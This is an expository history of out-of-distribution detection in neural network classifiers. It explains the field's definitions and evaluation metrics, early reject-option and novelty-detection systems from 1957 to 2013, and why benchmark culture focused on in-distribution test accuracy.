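# Early out-of-distribution detection for deep neural networks, and why in-distribution accuracy had dominated the field

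## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs to a trained classifier that are unlike its training data. It is needed because classifiers produce an answer for any input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small neural network to classify handwritten digits and then gave it images of random noise. The network still labeled each image as a digit, and on average it gave that digit a probability of 91%.

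A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. The image classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Researchers collect images that people have already labeled (the training set), and an optimization procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's answers mostly match the labels. They keep a separate collection of labeled images, the test set, out of training. The network's accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly. Since training and test images normally come from the same source, accuracy measures how well the network handles new images of a familiar kind, but not how it responds to noise.

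A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (they sum to 1.01 because of rounding). The classifier picks the class with the highest probability. That probability, here 0.94, is called the maximum softmax probability, and it is what people usually mean by the classifier's "confidence". Because softmax probabilities must sum to one and an ordinary classifier has no class for "none of these", all of the probability is divided among the known classes even when the image belongs to none of them.

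### What counts as out-of-distribution

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) gives the usual formal statement of the problem. The training images come from a probability distribution P, called the in-distribution, and Q is some other distribution over images, called the out-distribution. After training, the classifier receives a mixture of images from P and Q, and the detector must decide from each image alone which distribution it came from. The detector computes a score for the image and compares it with a threshold. It accepts the image as in-distribution if the score is above the threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. The score can be the maximum softmax probability or one of many other quantities.

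The definition is somewhat hard to apply literally, because a single image does not come labelled with its distribution, and nobody can write down the distribution of "photographs of cats". Experimenters therefore classify images by their source. They count images from the test set that belongs with the training data as in-distribution, and images from other datasets as OOD. This rule is workable, but it leaves open which differences between datasets should matter.

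A classifier trained on sharp photographs of cats and dogs will assign the label "cat" or "dog" to a blurred photograph of a cat, a sharp photograph of a pet so shaggy and tightly curled up that people disagree about what it is, and a photograph of an airplane.

The airplane is a clear case because no answer on the classifier's list is correct, so the only good response is to decline. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), calls this a semantic shift, in which classes appear that were not in the training set. The survey treats detecting such shifts as the core of OOD detection and adds that the detector must not reduce accuracy on the cats and dogs.

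Blurring the cat picture changes the image but not its correct label, so it is a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates the two kinds of shift by dividing an image's attributes into those that determine its category and those that can vary without changing it. Blur is in the second group. Most people would want the classifier to still label the blurred image "cat". Staying accurate under such changes is a different task, called OOD generalization, and a detector that flags every blurred cat works against it.

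Yang and colleagues accordingly describe the detection of covariate shift as controversial, though they allow exceptions. A hospital, for example, may want a diagnostic model to refuse any scan unlike those it trained on, even when the disease in the scan is familiar. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds a practical argument that different shifts call for different remedies, since an operator might clean up a noisy image, discard an irrelevant one, or retrain the model. So whether the blurred cat counts as OOD depends partly on what the classifier's makers want from it.

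Early work used the term OOD more loosely than later definitions do. Most early image experiments used pictures from outside the training classes. But Hendrycks and Gimpel also counted consumer product reviews as OOD for a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, although product reviews are also positive or negative. They also counted speech recordings overlaid with street or restaurant noise as OOD, although a human listener could still clearly hear the speaker. Later papers would call both cases covariate shifts.

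### Tasks that are easy to confuse with it

The photograph of the shaggy pet is in-distribution, because it comes from the same source as the training photographs and has a correct label, but it is hard to classify. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.55 and the animal is a cat, the classifier has made an ordinary mistake. Detecting such mistakes is called misclassification detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated this as a separate problem from OOD detection, but tested the same score on both. A related line of work, selective classification, gives the classifier a reject option to decline to answer when its confidence is too low. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, place misclassification detection and selective classification within the training distribution and OOD detection outside it.

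*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that it often isn't sensible to draw the line there. Papers on OOD detection tend to begin with the aim of catching a classifier's errors, but then test whether the detector can tell which dataset an image came from. These two aims can call for different answers. In the paper's example, a classifier for apes and bears is shown apes of breeds missing from its training data, a meerkat, and a house number. The unfamiliar apes still have a correct label on the list, and the classifier may well get them right, so it is unclear why a detector should be rewarded for flagging them. Meanwhile, the standard test penalizes a detector for flagging a familiar-looking bear that the classifier has labeled an ape, even though a user would want to know about that error.

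The objection is strongest for blurred cats and shaggy pets. It is much weaker for airplanes, because every answer the classifier could give is wrong, so "unlike the training data" and "misclassified" describe the same images. Jaeger and colleagues in effect concede this by proposing that tests on new classes leave misclassified in-distribution images out of the count, to keep the focus on the new classes.

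Calibration also concerns confidence, but it differs from detection performance. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so it should be right for about 80% of the pets to which it assigns 0.8. A detector's performance depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were squared, a calibrated classifier would no longer be calibrated, but the order would stay the same and the detector would perform exactly as before. A classifier can also be calibrated and useless for detection. If it is right 90% of the time and assigns 0.9 to every input, it is perfectly calibrated on its own test set, but its confidence can't be used to tell a cat from an airplane. Yang and colleagues note that calibration concerns in-distribution data only, which is why good calibration on the test set doesn't guarantee anything about the classifier's confidence on airplanes.

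Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered to fool a classifier. An attacker might take a sharp photograph of a cat and compute a small change to its pixels that lowers the probability of "cat" until the classifier labels it "dog". Yang and colleagues classify these images as covariate shift, since the animal is still a cat. But unlike an ordinary out-of-distribution image, such as a photograph of an airplane, an adversarial image can be designed to evade the detector too if the attacker knows about it. Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial images to a separate paper.

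Several older fields deal with unfamiliar data under other names. In anomaly detection, the cats and dogs would together count as "normal", and the detector would not have to tell them apart. Typical uses are finding defects on a production line or fraudulent payments. Novelty detection is similar, and the two terms are often used interchangeably, though people who use the term "novelty" tend to mean something worth studying rather than a fault. Outlier detection has no separate test stage; the analyst has all the data from the start and looks for items that don't fit, for example to clean a dataset.

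Open set recognition is the task most similar to OOD detection. It requires a classifier to label the known classes correctly and reject inputs from classes it never saw in training, as the cat-dog classifier should reject the airplane. According to Yang and colleagues, the remaining differences between the two tasks are mostly matters of convention. Researchers in open set recognition usually split one dataset, training on some of its classes and holding back the rest as unknowns. Researchers in OOD detection usually take the unknowns from another dataset, and they are freer to use extra data in training.

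Surveys disagree on some of these boundaries. Lu and colleagues describe anomaly detectors as trained only on normal samples, whereas Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say the training data may contain some abnormal samples. Salehi and colleagues also observe that the fields developed independently and borrowed little from one another. It is probably best to treat the names as labels for research communities, each with its own customary tests, and to check what the detector had to do in each experiment.

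### Measuring a detector

Accuracy, the natural measure for a classifier, works badly for a detector. Suppose that 1,000 photographs reach the cat-dog classifier and 10 of them show airplanes. A detector that accepts every photograph is 99% accurate but catches none of the airplanes. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this as their reason for using other measures. They also noted that any count of right and wrong decisions depends on the detector's threshold.

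A small example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose a detector accepts any image that scores above the threshold. Four pet images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD images score 0.97, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40.

| Threshold | Pets accepted | OOD images accepted | Mistakes out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 |
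| 0.96 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 |
| 0.98 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 |

Thresholds of 0.58 and 0.80 both produce two mistakes. At 0.58 the detector accepts two OOD images, while at 0.80 it accepts one OOD image and rejects one pet image. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and a researcher comparing detectors in general usually doesn't know how harmful each would be in someone else's application.

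AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. With in-distribution images as the positive class, the true positive rate is the share of pets accepted and the false positive rate is the share of OOD images accepted. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered, and AUROC is the area beneath it. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. The example has 16 pairs to compare. The pet at 0.99 scores higher than all four OOD images, the pets at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than three each, and the pet at 0.60 scores higher than two. The pet therefore has the higher score in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 75%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and perfect separation gives 100%.

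An average over every threshold can flatter a detector, because nobody deploys one at every threshold. FPR95 looks at a single operating point. Lower the threshold until the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and report the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts there. With only four pets, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to fall below 0.60 and two of the four OOD images slip in, for an FPR95 of 50%. Lower is better. One result in Liang and colleagues shows how differently the two measures can read. Testing maximum softmax probability on a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with cropped pictures from another collection as the OOD inputs, they recorded an AUROC of 95.3%, which sounds close to solved. The FPR95 was 34.7%, so more than a third of the foreign pictures would have got through. (They also report a "detection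 error", but at this operating point it is just half the FPR95 plus 2.5 percentage points.)

The last of the common measures, AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are positive. One standard way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive. The precisions for the four pets are 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 2/3, so the AUPR is about 77%. If the OOD images are the positive class and the ranking runs from the bottom up, the same eight scores give about 83%. Papers therefore have to state which class is positive, and many report both values.

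AUPR also depends on the ratio of in-distribution to OOD inputs. If each OOD image in the example were replaced with ten that have the same score, the AUPR for pets would drop from 77% to about 39%. AUROC would stay at 75% and FPR95 at 50%, since both depend only on rates within each group. When papers use different numbers of OOD images, differences in their AUPR partly reflect those numbers. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported a random detector's AUPR beside each of their AUPR results.

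Their reason for reporting AUPR has held up less well. They wrote that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, and that AUPR adjusts for this. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) had similarly argued, in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, that ROC plots can be visually misleading on imbalanced data. But McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that AUPR is not in general the better measure in such cases.

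The proof starts from the false positive rate at the score of each positive. In the example those rates are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. AUROC is one minus their average, or 3/4. AUPR divides each rate by the share of all inputs scoring above that point before averaging, so a mistake near the top of the ranking lowers AUPR more than one near the bottom. The choice between the measures should therefore depend on which mistakes matter most, however rare either group is. Someone concerned mainly about airplanes that the detector accepts with very high scores has a good reason to look at AUPR with pets as the positive class, though the early papers gave a different reason.

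### The datasets

Researchers in this field use the same few image datasets repeatedly. LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe MNIST as 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all centered and scaled to the same size. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes that include cats, dogs and airplanes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in 100 narrower classes. SVHN has more than 600,000 images of digits cropped from house numbers in Google Street View. ImageNet is far larger, and most researchers use the name for the version in its annual recognition challenge. That challenge began in 2010, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), and its 2012 edition had 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training images.

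Whether a dataset is out-of-distribution depends on what the network was trained on. House numbers are a semantic shift for a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has no digit classes, but a covariate shift for one trained on MNIST, which has the same digits in handwritten form. Class definitions can also make the labels debatable. Krizhevsky, who helped create the CIFAR datasets, notes on their web page that neither "automobile" nor "truck" in CIFAR-10 includes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100. When CIFAR-100 is the out-of-distribution set, a CIFAR-10 detector that accepts a pickup as a truck is therefore marked wrong, though many drivers would call a pickup a truck.

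Detection researchers borrowed these datasets from a field that used them to compare classifiers by their test error. By 2016 that error was already low on the easier datasets. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, one network misclassified 1.69% of MNIST test images and another misclassified just under 5% of CIFAR-10 test images. Yet they still described the detection of errors and OOD inputs as "underexplored". How did early detectors work with networks that had no "none of these" output? And why had deep learning researchers, who had worked so hard to reduce the last few percent of test error, given detection so little attention?

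## How earlier classifiers rejected unfamiliar inputs, 1970 to 2013

When Hendrycks and Gimpel called the detection of errors and OOD inputs underexplored in 2016, classifiers that could reject inputs had existed for about sixty years. Engineers who built machines to read printed characters expected them to reject some characters. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) describes the popular way of interpreting a test, which was to measure the share of patterns the machine misread and the share it rejected. But a machine can reject an input because it is hard to classify or because it is unlike anything in the training data, and only the second kind of rejection is OOD detection.

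### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, worked out a rule for when a machine should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the rule to a 1957 paper by Chow. Chow returned to it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

Let m be the probability of the classifier's top class, and let W_c, W_r and W_e be the costs of a correct answer, a rejection and an error. Answering costs m·W_c + (1 − m)·W_e on average, and rejecting costs W_r. Rejecting is therefore cheaper whenever

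m < 1 − t, where t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c).

If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a rejection and 10 for an error, then t is 0.1 and the classifier should reject any input whose top probability is below 0.9. For the shaggy pet with a top probability of 0.55, the average penalty for answering would be 4.5, compared with 1 for rejecting, so the classifier should pass it to a person. With two classes, the top probability can't fall below one half, so the classifier should always answer if the penalty for a rejection is more than half the penalty for an error.

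Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rate. An input exactly at the threshold has a probability t of being misclassified, so rejecting a few more such inputs removes errors at a rate of t per rejection. Adding up these savings over all stricter thresholds gives

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s),

where R(s) is the share of inputs rejected when the threshold parameter is s. This had a practical use. An engineer could estimate a reader's error rate from unlabeled documents by counting rejections at each threshold, without paying anyone to look for mistakes.

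All of this depends on the probabilities being right, and they can be right only for inputs that belong to the known classes. Suppose that one measurement separates cats from dogs, which are equally common. Cats average −2 and dogs average 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of "dog" at measurement x as 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). With t at 0.1, Chow's rule rejects animals between about −0.55 and 0.55, where the two curves overlap. A typical dog, at 2, gets a probability of 0.9997. An airplane that measures 10 is eight standard deviations from the average dog, but its probability of "dog" is even closer to 1, so the rule accepts it as a dog.

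The formula behind this is p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y)/p(x), where p(x) is the input density, or how common such measurements are among cats and dogs together. A measurement of 10 is extremely rare among dogs and far rarer among cats. Dividing by p(x) removes the information that it is rare among both and leaves only the comparison between them.

Chow's proof is correct, but it assumes that every input comes from one of the known classes. On that assumption, an animal measuring 10 is almost certainly a dog. (Chow excludes any region where the input density is zero.) The error estimate depends on the same assumption. If the inputs included airplanes and the classifier assigned each one to a known class with probability 0.95, the formula would add only 0.05 errors for each accepted airplane, although each is a whole error.

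The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses "ambiguity rejection" for rejecting inputs where classes overlap and "novelty rejection" for rejecting inputs far from the training data. It cites papers on novelty rejection from 1985 onward. So by the time neural networks became popular in the late 1980s, pattern recognition researchers already had names and methods for both kinds of rejection.

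### Reading zip codes

One of the first neural networks to work on real-world images had a reject option. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) describes a system built at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read digits from envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. The system rescaled each digit, removed its slant and thinned its strokes to lines. It then matched the result against 49 small templates for features such as stroke ends, combined the matches into 18 maps, and recorded each map on a 3 by 5 grid. A small network with 40 hidden units turned the grid values into one activation for each possible digit.

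The system measured its confidence by the gap between its most active output and the second most active, and rejected the digit if the gap was too small. The Post Office could then find the destination by other means, which was expensive but much less so than misdelivering the letter. Denker and colleagues wrote that the aim was to minimize the cost of the whole operation, which is the same reasoning Chow used.

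Without rejection, the system misread about 6% of the test digits. When it rejected 14% of them, it misread only 1% of the rest. For every 10,000 digits, rejecting 1,400 reduced the number of errors from about 600 to 86, but it also discarded 886 correct answers. Rejection is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a rejection, which was probably true of misdirected mail.

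A year later, much of the same group reported a lower rejection rate at the same 1% error. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) replaced most of the hand-designed processing with learned features and rejected about 9% of the digits, compared with Denker's 14%. This was the improvement that mattered to the Post Office. By LeCun's (1989) account, the new database was a superset of the old one, so the comparison is rough but fair.

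These tests measured only ambiguity rejection, because every test image was a digit. A mail-sorting machine also receives images that are not whole, single digits. Denker and colleagues noted that digits on envelopes often touch or break apart, and that stray marks are common. A program that cuts a zip code into separate characters will sometimes pass on half of a 4, or a 1 joined to a 7. Such an image may not produce two similar activations. If it resembles only a 1, the gap is large and the system accepts it.

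In *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, Bromley and Denker (1993) added images that were not digits to the training data. Training a network only on digits does not penalize strong responses to anything else. One way to use the rubbish images, in a network with one output per digit, is to set a low target for every output, so that training discourages confident answers to non-digits. The network may still respond confidently to rubbish unlike the images it was trained on. Outlier Exposure, published in 2018, applied much the same idea to deep networks and also depended on the choice of images.

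### Modeling the inputs

Rubbish inputs are easy to collect in a post office, but in many other settings nobody can predict what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Another approach is to learn what familiar inputs look like and measure how far each new input differs from them.

Pomerleau (1992), in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, used input reconstruction to estimate the reliability of a network that steered a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through a small hidden layer, and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau added 960 outputs, one for each pixel, and trained the network to reproduce its input there while it learned to steer. Training took about three minutes, on several hundred images recorded while a person drove a quarter to half a mile.

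The hidden layer was too small to store an arbitrary picture, so it learned to encode what the training images had in common, such as the positions of road edges and lane markers. The network therefore reconstructed an image of a familiar road mostly intact but badly distorted an image of a fork in the road. Pomerleau measured the match by the correlation between the input image and its reconstruction. Unlike a pixel-by-pixel distance, correlation does not change when one image is brighter or has more contrast.

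On a quarter-mile stretch where a one-lane path turned into a two-lane street, Pomerleau compared the reconstruction error with the steering error, the difference between the network's steering and a person's. The two errors had a correlation of 0.92, but this comes from a single drive, and the appearance of the second lane could account for much of the agreement. The van drove more slowly when reconstruction was poor. It also ran several networks at once, each trained on a different type of road, and steered with whichever one reconstructed the scene best. It drove this way on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Because each network's score did not depend on the others, poor scores from all of them could also show that none suited the current road.

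Pomerleau said that the method depended on having few hidden units and a narrow range of training images. It also measured how familiar the whole image was, so an unusual shadow could lower the score even when the steering was fine. The method has been difficult to scale up. In a talk called *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) warned that a deep network with too much capacity learns to compress images in general, and so reconstructs unfamiliar ones well too. He said that very few people can get the approach to work.

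Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, directly estimated the input density p(x), which drops out of Chow's rule. Training minimizes the average error over the training data, so regions with almost no examples barely affect what the network learns. Its output in those regions depends on what it learned elsewhere. Bishop therefore proposed fitting a separate density model to the training inputs, computing the density of each new input, and distrusting the network where the density is low.

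The cat and dog measurements show how this complements Chow's rule. Suppose that the density detector rejects anything with a density below 0.01.

| Measurement | Top class probability | Input density | Chow's rule (threshold 0.9) | Density detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, a typical dog | 0.9997 | 0.20 | accepts | accepts |
| 0, midway between cats and dogs | 0.50 | 0.054 | rejects | accepts |
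| 10, the airplane | almost 1 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | accepts | rejects |

Neither detector can replace the other, since each accepts an input that the other rejects for good reason.

Bishop applied his method to monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry several substances at once. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* argues that a key obstacle to using neural networks in industry was the difficulty of showing that their outputs would stay reliable in routine use. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) applied a similar idea to detecting epileptic seizures in medical recordings, which is anomaly detection rather than OOD detection in the strict sense. They represented normal states as a mixture of bell curves, adding curves during training, and then reused the threshold from training as the boundary for novelty. This left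 fewer thresholds to choose by hand.

### An "unknown" class for antenna faults

*Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1993) explains most clearly why ordinary classifiers need such additions. Smyth worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which uses large antennas to track spacecraft, and wanted a neural network to recognize faults in the machinery that points them. The network learned to recognize normal operation and three common faults. But an antenna can fail in thousands of ways. Each rare fault is very unlikely, yet at least one will probably occur eventually, and nobody can collect training data for them all.

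Smyth distinguished two types of classifier. A discriminative model, such as an ordinary neural network, learns p(y|x) directly. A generative model learns what the inputs from each class look like and derives p(y|x) from that. Smyth wrote that discriminative models have "no built-in mechanism" for detecting data unlike their training data. Generative models do, but they need more data, particularly when each input consists of many numbers, because they have to describe the inputs in full, not just find the boundary between classes.

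Smyth's solution used both. The neural network supplied probabilities for the four known states on the assumption that one of them was correct. A density model, fitted to all the training inputs together, supplied p(x|known). Smyth then added a fifth state, "unknown", with a density and a prior probability of its own. Bayes' rule gives

p(unknown|x) = p(x|unknown)p(unknown) / [p(x|unknown)p(unknown) + p(x|known)p(known)],

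and the four known states share the remaining probability in the proportions given by the network.

The difficulty is choosing p(x|unknown), the density of data nobody has seen. Smyth used a flat density over a bounded range. If that range is −20 to 20 for the cat-dog measurement, the density is 1/40. With a 10% prior probability of "unknown", the typical dog has a 1.4% probability of being unknown, the animal midway between cats and dogs about 5%, and the airplane almost 100%. But doubling the range would halve the density and roughly halve the first two figures. Nothing in the data determines the right range, and Smyth called the choice "basically ill-posed". Setting a density threshold directly has the same problem, because someone has to choose the threshold.

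Smyth tested the system on an antenna at Goldstone, California. The system used 12 numbers computed from each four-second window of sensor readings and smoothed its estimates over time. Engineers deliberately introduced two of the known faults. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, before they had introduced either one, the system classified the readings as "unknown". A later inspection of the sensor data found large disturbances of unknown origin in that period, though the result had first looked like a false alarm. A version without the density model also detected a problem but labeled it as one of the known faults. The density model alone detected unknown states about as well as the combined system, but was significantly worse at telling the known ones apart.

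In further trials, Smyth left some known faults out of the network's training and introduced them later. He reported that the system classified them as unknown in every case, but he didn't say how many trials he ran, so the result is hard to evaluate. Open set researchers later used the same design. The density model used only 2 of the 12 numbers, the ones judged most sensitive to change, because densities are hard to estimate with many inputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and fitting useful densities to images became possible only with deep density models. Smyth nevertheless considered unfamiliar inputs a general problem, and wrote that automated medical diagnosis systems should always include novelty detection.

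### Open set recognition

Computer vision researchers faced the same problem when they applied classifiers outside the laboratory. Dietterich recalls a project to judge the health of streams by counting the insects in them. Entomologists collected about 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the resulting classifier was about 90% accurate. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and stream samples also contain leaves and trash. In 2011 the team made a simple estimate that, at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the classifier would reject 20% of insects from the 54 groups and accept 20% of other insects. Dietterich concluded that, despite its 90% accuracy, the classifier wasn't usable until someone solved the problem of new classes.

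Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave this problem a formal definition. A standard classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its known classes. In the one-dimensional example, everything above 0 is a dog, however far the scale extends. They called the region far from any training example "open space", and defined the open space risk of a class as the share of its territory that lies there:

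R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large region that contains both O and the training examples. In this example, S runs from −20 to 20, and anything more than three standard deviations from the average dog counts as open space for "dog". The classifier answers "dog" from 0 to 20, and the part from 5 to 20 is open, so the risk is 75%. If it answers "dog" only from 0 to 6, the open part shrinks to 5 to 6, and the risk falls to 17%.

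Training then minimizes a weighted sum of this risk and the ordinary error on the training data. Both terms are necessary, because minimizing open space risk alone could produce a useless classifier that rejects everything, and minimizing training error alone would not penalize accepting inputs in regions without training examples. Their own method, the 1-vs-set machine, started from a linear classifier, whose boundary is a flat plane, added a second plane parallel to the first, and accepted only inputs between the two.

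Two boundaries are enough to enclose a class when there is only one measurement, but with thousands of measurements the slab between two parallel planes extends without limit along the planes, so the method reduces open space but still leaves an infinite amount of it. Open space risk also involves a form of Smyth's difficulty, because someone has to decide how far from the training data open space begins and how to measure that distance. For photographs, distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same thing. The definition did make the refusal to label empty regions part of the training objective, whereas earlier systems had mostly added it afterward. OpenMax later adapted open set ideas to deep networks.

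### Where rejection remained part of the job

The people who worked on these problems usually had a machine in operation whose mistakes would have consequences for someone, as with the pipelines, the antennas and the mail. Biometric systems routinely encounter strangers. The US government's Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2002 included a "watch list" task, in which a system had to decide whether a person was on a list before identifying them. Speech researchers had a similar problem in checking whether a caller was who they claimed to be. *Speaker Verification Using Adapted Gaussian Mixture Models* (Reynolds, Quatieri and Dunn, 2000) compared how well a recording fitted a model of the claimed speaker with how well it fitted a model of speakers in general, and accepted the claim only if the first fit was sufficiently better.

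Much of the neural network work appeared in the field's main venues, including papers by Denker, Pomerleau and Smyth at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the conference that later became central to deep learning. At least some neural network researchers had therefore considered unfamiliar inputs, but their papers had almost no common basis for comparison. Pomerleau's score came from a road in Pennsylvania and Smyth's from an antenna in California, and neither paper provided a standard set of unfamiliar inputs on which later researchers could try to do better.

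Researchers at first used MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, to measure rejection as well as accuracy. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, tested LeNet-5 on it, the network that became the model for later image classifiers. They compared methods by test error and by the share of digits that a method had to reject to bring its error down to 0.5%, and noted that the second figure matters more in many applications. They also considered images that were not characters. The final layer of LeNet-5 measured the distance between the network's features and a fixed pattern for each character, which they preferred to ordinary outputs partly because an untypical image was likely to be far from every pattern. Their check-reading system for banks read 82% of a test set of business checks correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%.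 The previous system had also misread 1%, but had rejected 31%.

Later comparisons on MNIST mostly left out the rejection rate. The dataset's web page, where LeCun, Cortes and Burges collected results from many papers, gives test error rate as the only measure of each method's performance. Some of those papers may have reported rejection, but it did not affect a method's place in the list. Two classifiers that misclassified the same number of digits received the same score, even if one assigned low confidence to its mistakes and the other high confidence.

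## Why accuracy on in-distribution data became the measure of progress

Test error became the usual measure of a classifier partly because it takes little computation and gives a precise estimate of how often the classifier will be wrong in future, provided that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test images.

### What a test score estimates

Suppose that a classifier would misclassify a share R of an endless supply of images from the distribution P. Researchers have only n test images, so they count the mistakes on those. If the images are independent draws from P, the share of mistakes equals R on average, and it typically misses R by about one standard error, which is

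√(R(1 − R) / n).

If a classifier gets 5% of 10,000 test images wrong, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.22 percentage points, so its true error is probably between about 4.6% and 5.4%. This calculation works for any classifier, so researchers can measure how often a network is wrong without understanding how it reaches its answers.

One test set can also serve many classifiers. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, explain that when k classifiers share n test images, the worst of the k estimates is off by an amount that grows only in proportion to √(log k / n). On the standard version of this bound, 10,000 images are enough to estimate one classifier's error to within 1.4 points with 95% confidence, a thousand classifiers' errors to within 2.3 points, and a million classifiers' errors to within 3 points. (These are worst-case guarantees, which is why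 even the first is wider than the interval above.)

The bound assumes that nobody chose the classifiers by looking at earlier results on the same test images, but researchers routinely did. Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook warned against "training on the testing data", and researchers have since run tens of thousands of evaluations on popular test sets. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, concludes that benchmarks worked even though they shouldn't have.

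The assumption about P is harder to do without. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain that a low test error supports the conclusion that a classifier will rarely be wrong on a distribution only if there are enough test images, drawn independently from that distribution and independent of the classifier. Any broader conclusion, such as that the field is getting better at image classification in general, needs further assumptions. Learning theory has the same limit. In the framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner succeeds if it will probably have a low error on new examples from the distribution that supplied its training examples, so the guarantee does not extend to any other distribution.

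In the earlier cat-dog example, suppose one classifier labels every measurement above 0 "dog", while another does so only from 0 to 6 and rejects anything higher. Only about one animal in 63,000 measures more than 6, so a test set of 10,000 animals would most likely contain none, and the two classifiers would get the same score. But if an airplane measures 10, the first classifier labels it "dog", while the second correctly rejects it.

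The second classifier would not do better than the first on a bigger test set. Any animal above 6 is almost certainly a dog, and accuracy counts a rejection as a wrong answer, so declining to answer can lower a classifier's accuracy but never raise it.

If a kind of input makes up one in a thousand draws from P, a classifier's behavior on it can change the accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than half the standard error of an accuracy measured on 10,000 images. If that kind of input never occurs under P, the classifier's behavior on it can't change the accuracy at all.

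LeCun, Cortes and Burges built MNIST from digits collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose training set came from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and whose test set came from 500 high school students. To meet the shared-distribution assumption, they mixed the two groups' digits and split the mixture into new training and test sets. They explained on the dataset's web page that conclusions from learning experiments should not depend on which samples end up in the training set and which in the test set.

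That is a sensible rule for comparing learning methods, but it removed a ready-made test of how classifiers handle unfamiliar handwriting from what became the best-known image benchmark. (It would have been a test of OOD generalization, since students and census workers write the same ten digits.)

### Shared tests and public rankings

Shared test sets are almost as old as machine learning. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and stored them on punch cards. Highleyman mailed copies to other researchers, including Woody Bledsoe, who trained a classifier on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. Chow, who devised the reject rule, used the same split and got 41.7% of the 360 test characters wrong, with a standard error of at least 2.6 points. Hardt and Recht call Highleyman's data the first machine learning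 benchmark, but estimate that fewer than twenty copies may ever have circulated.

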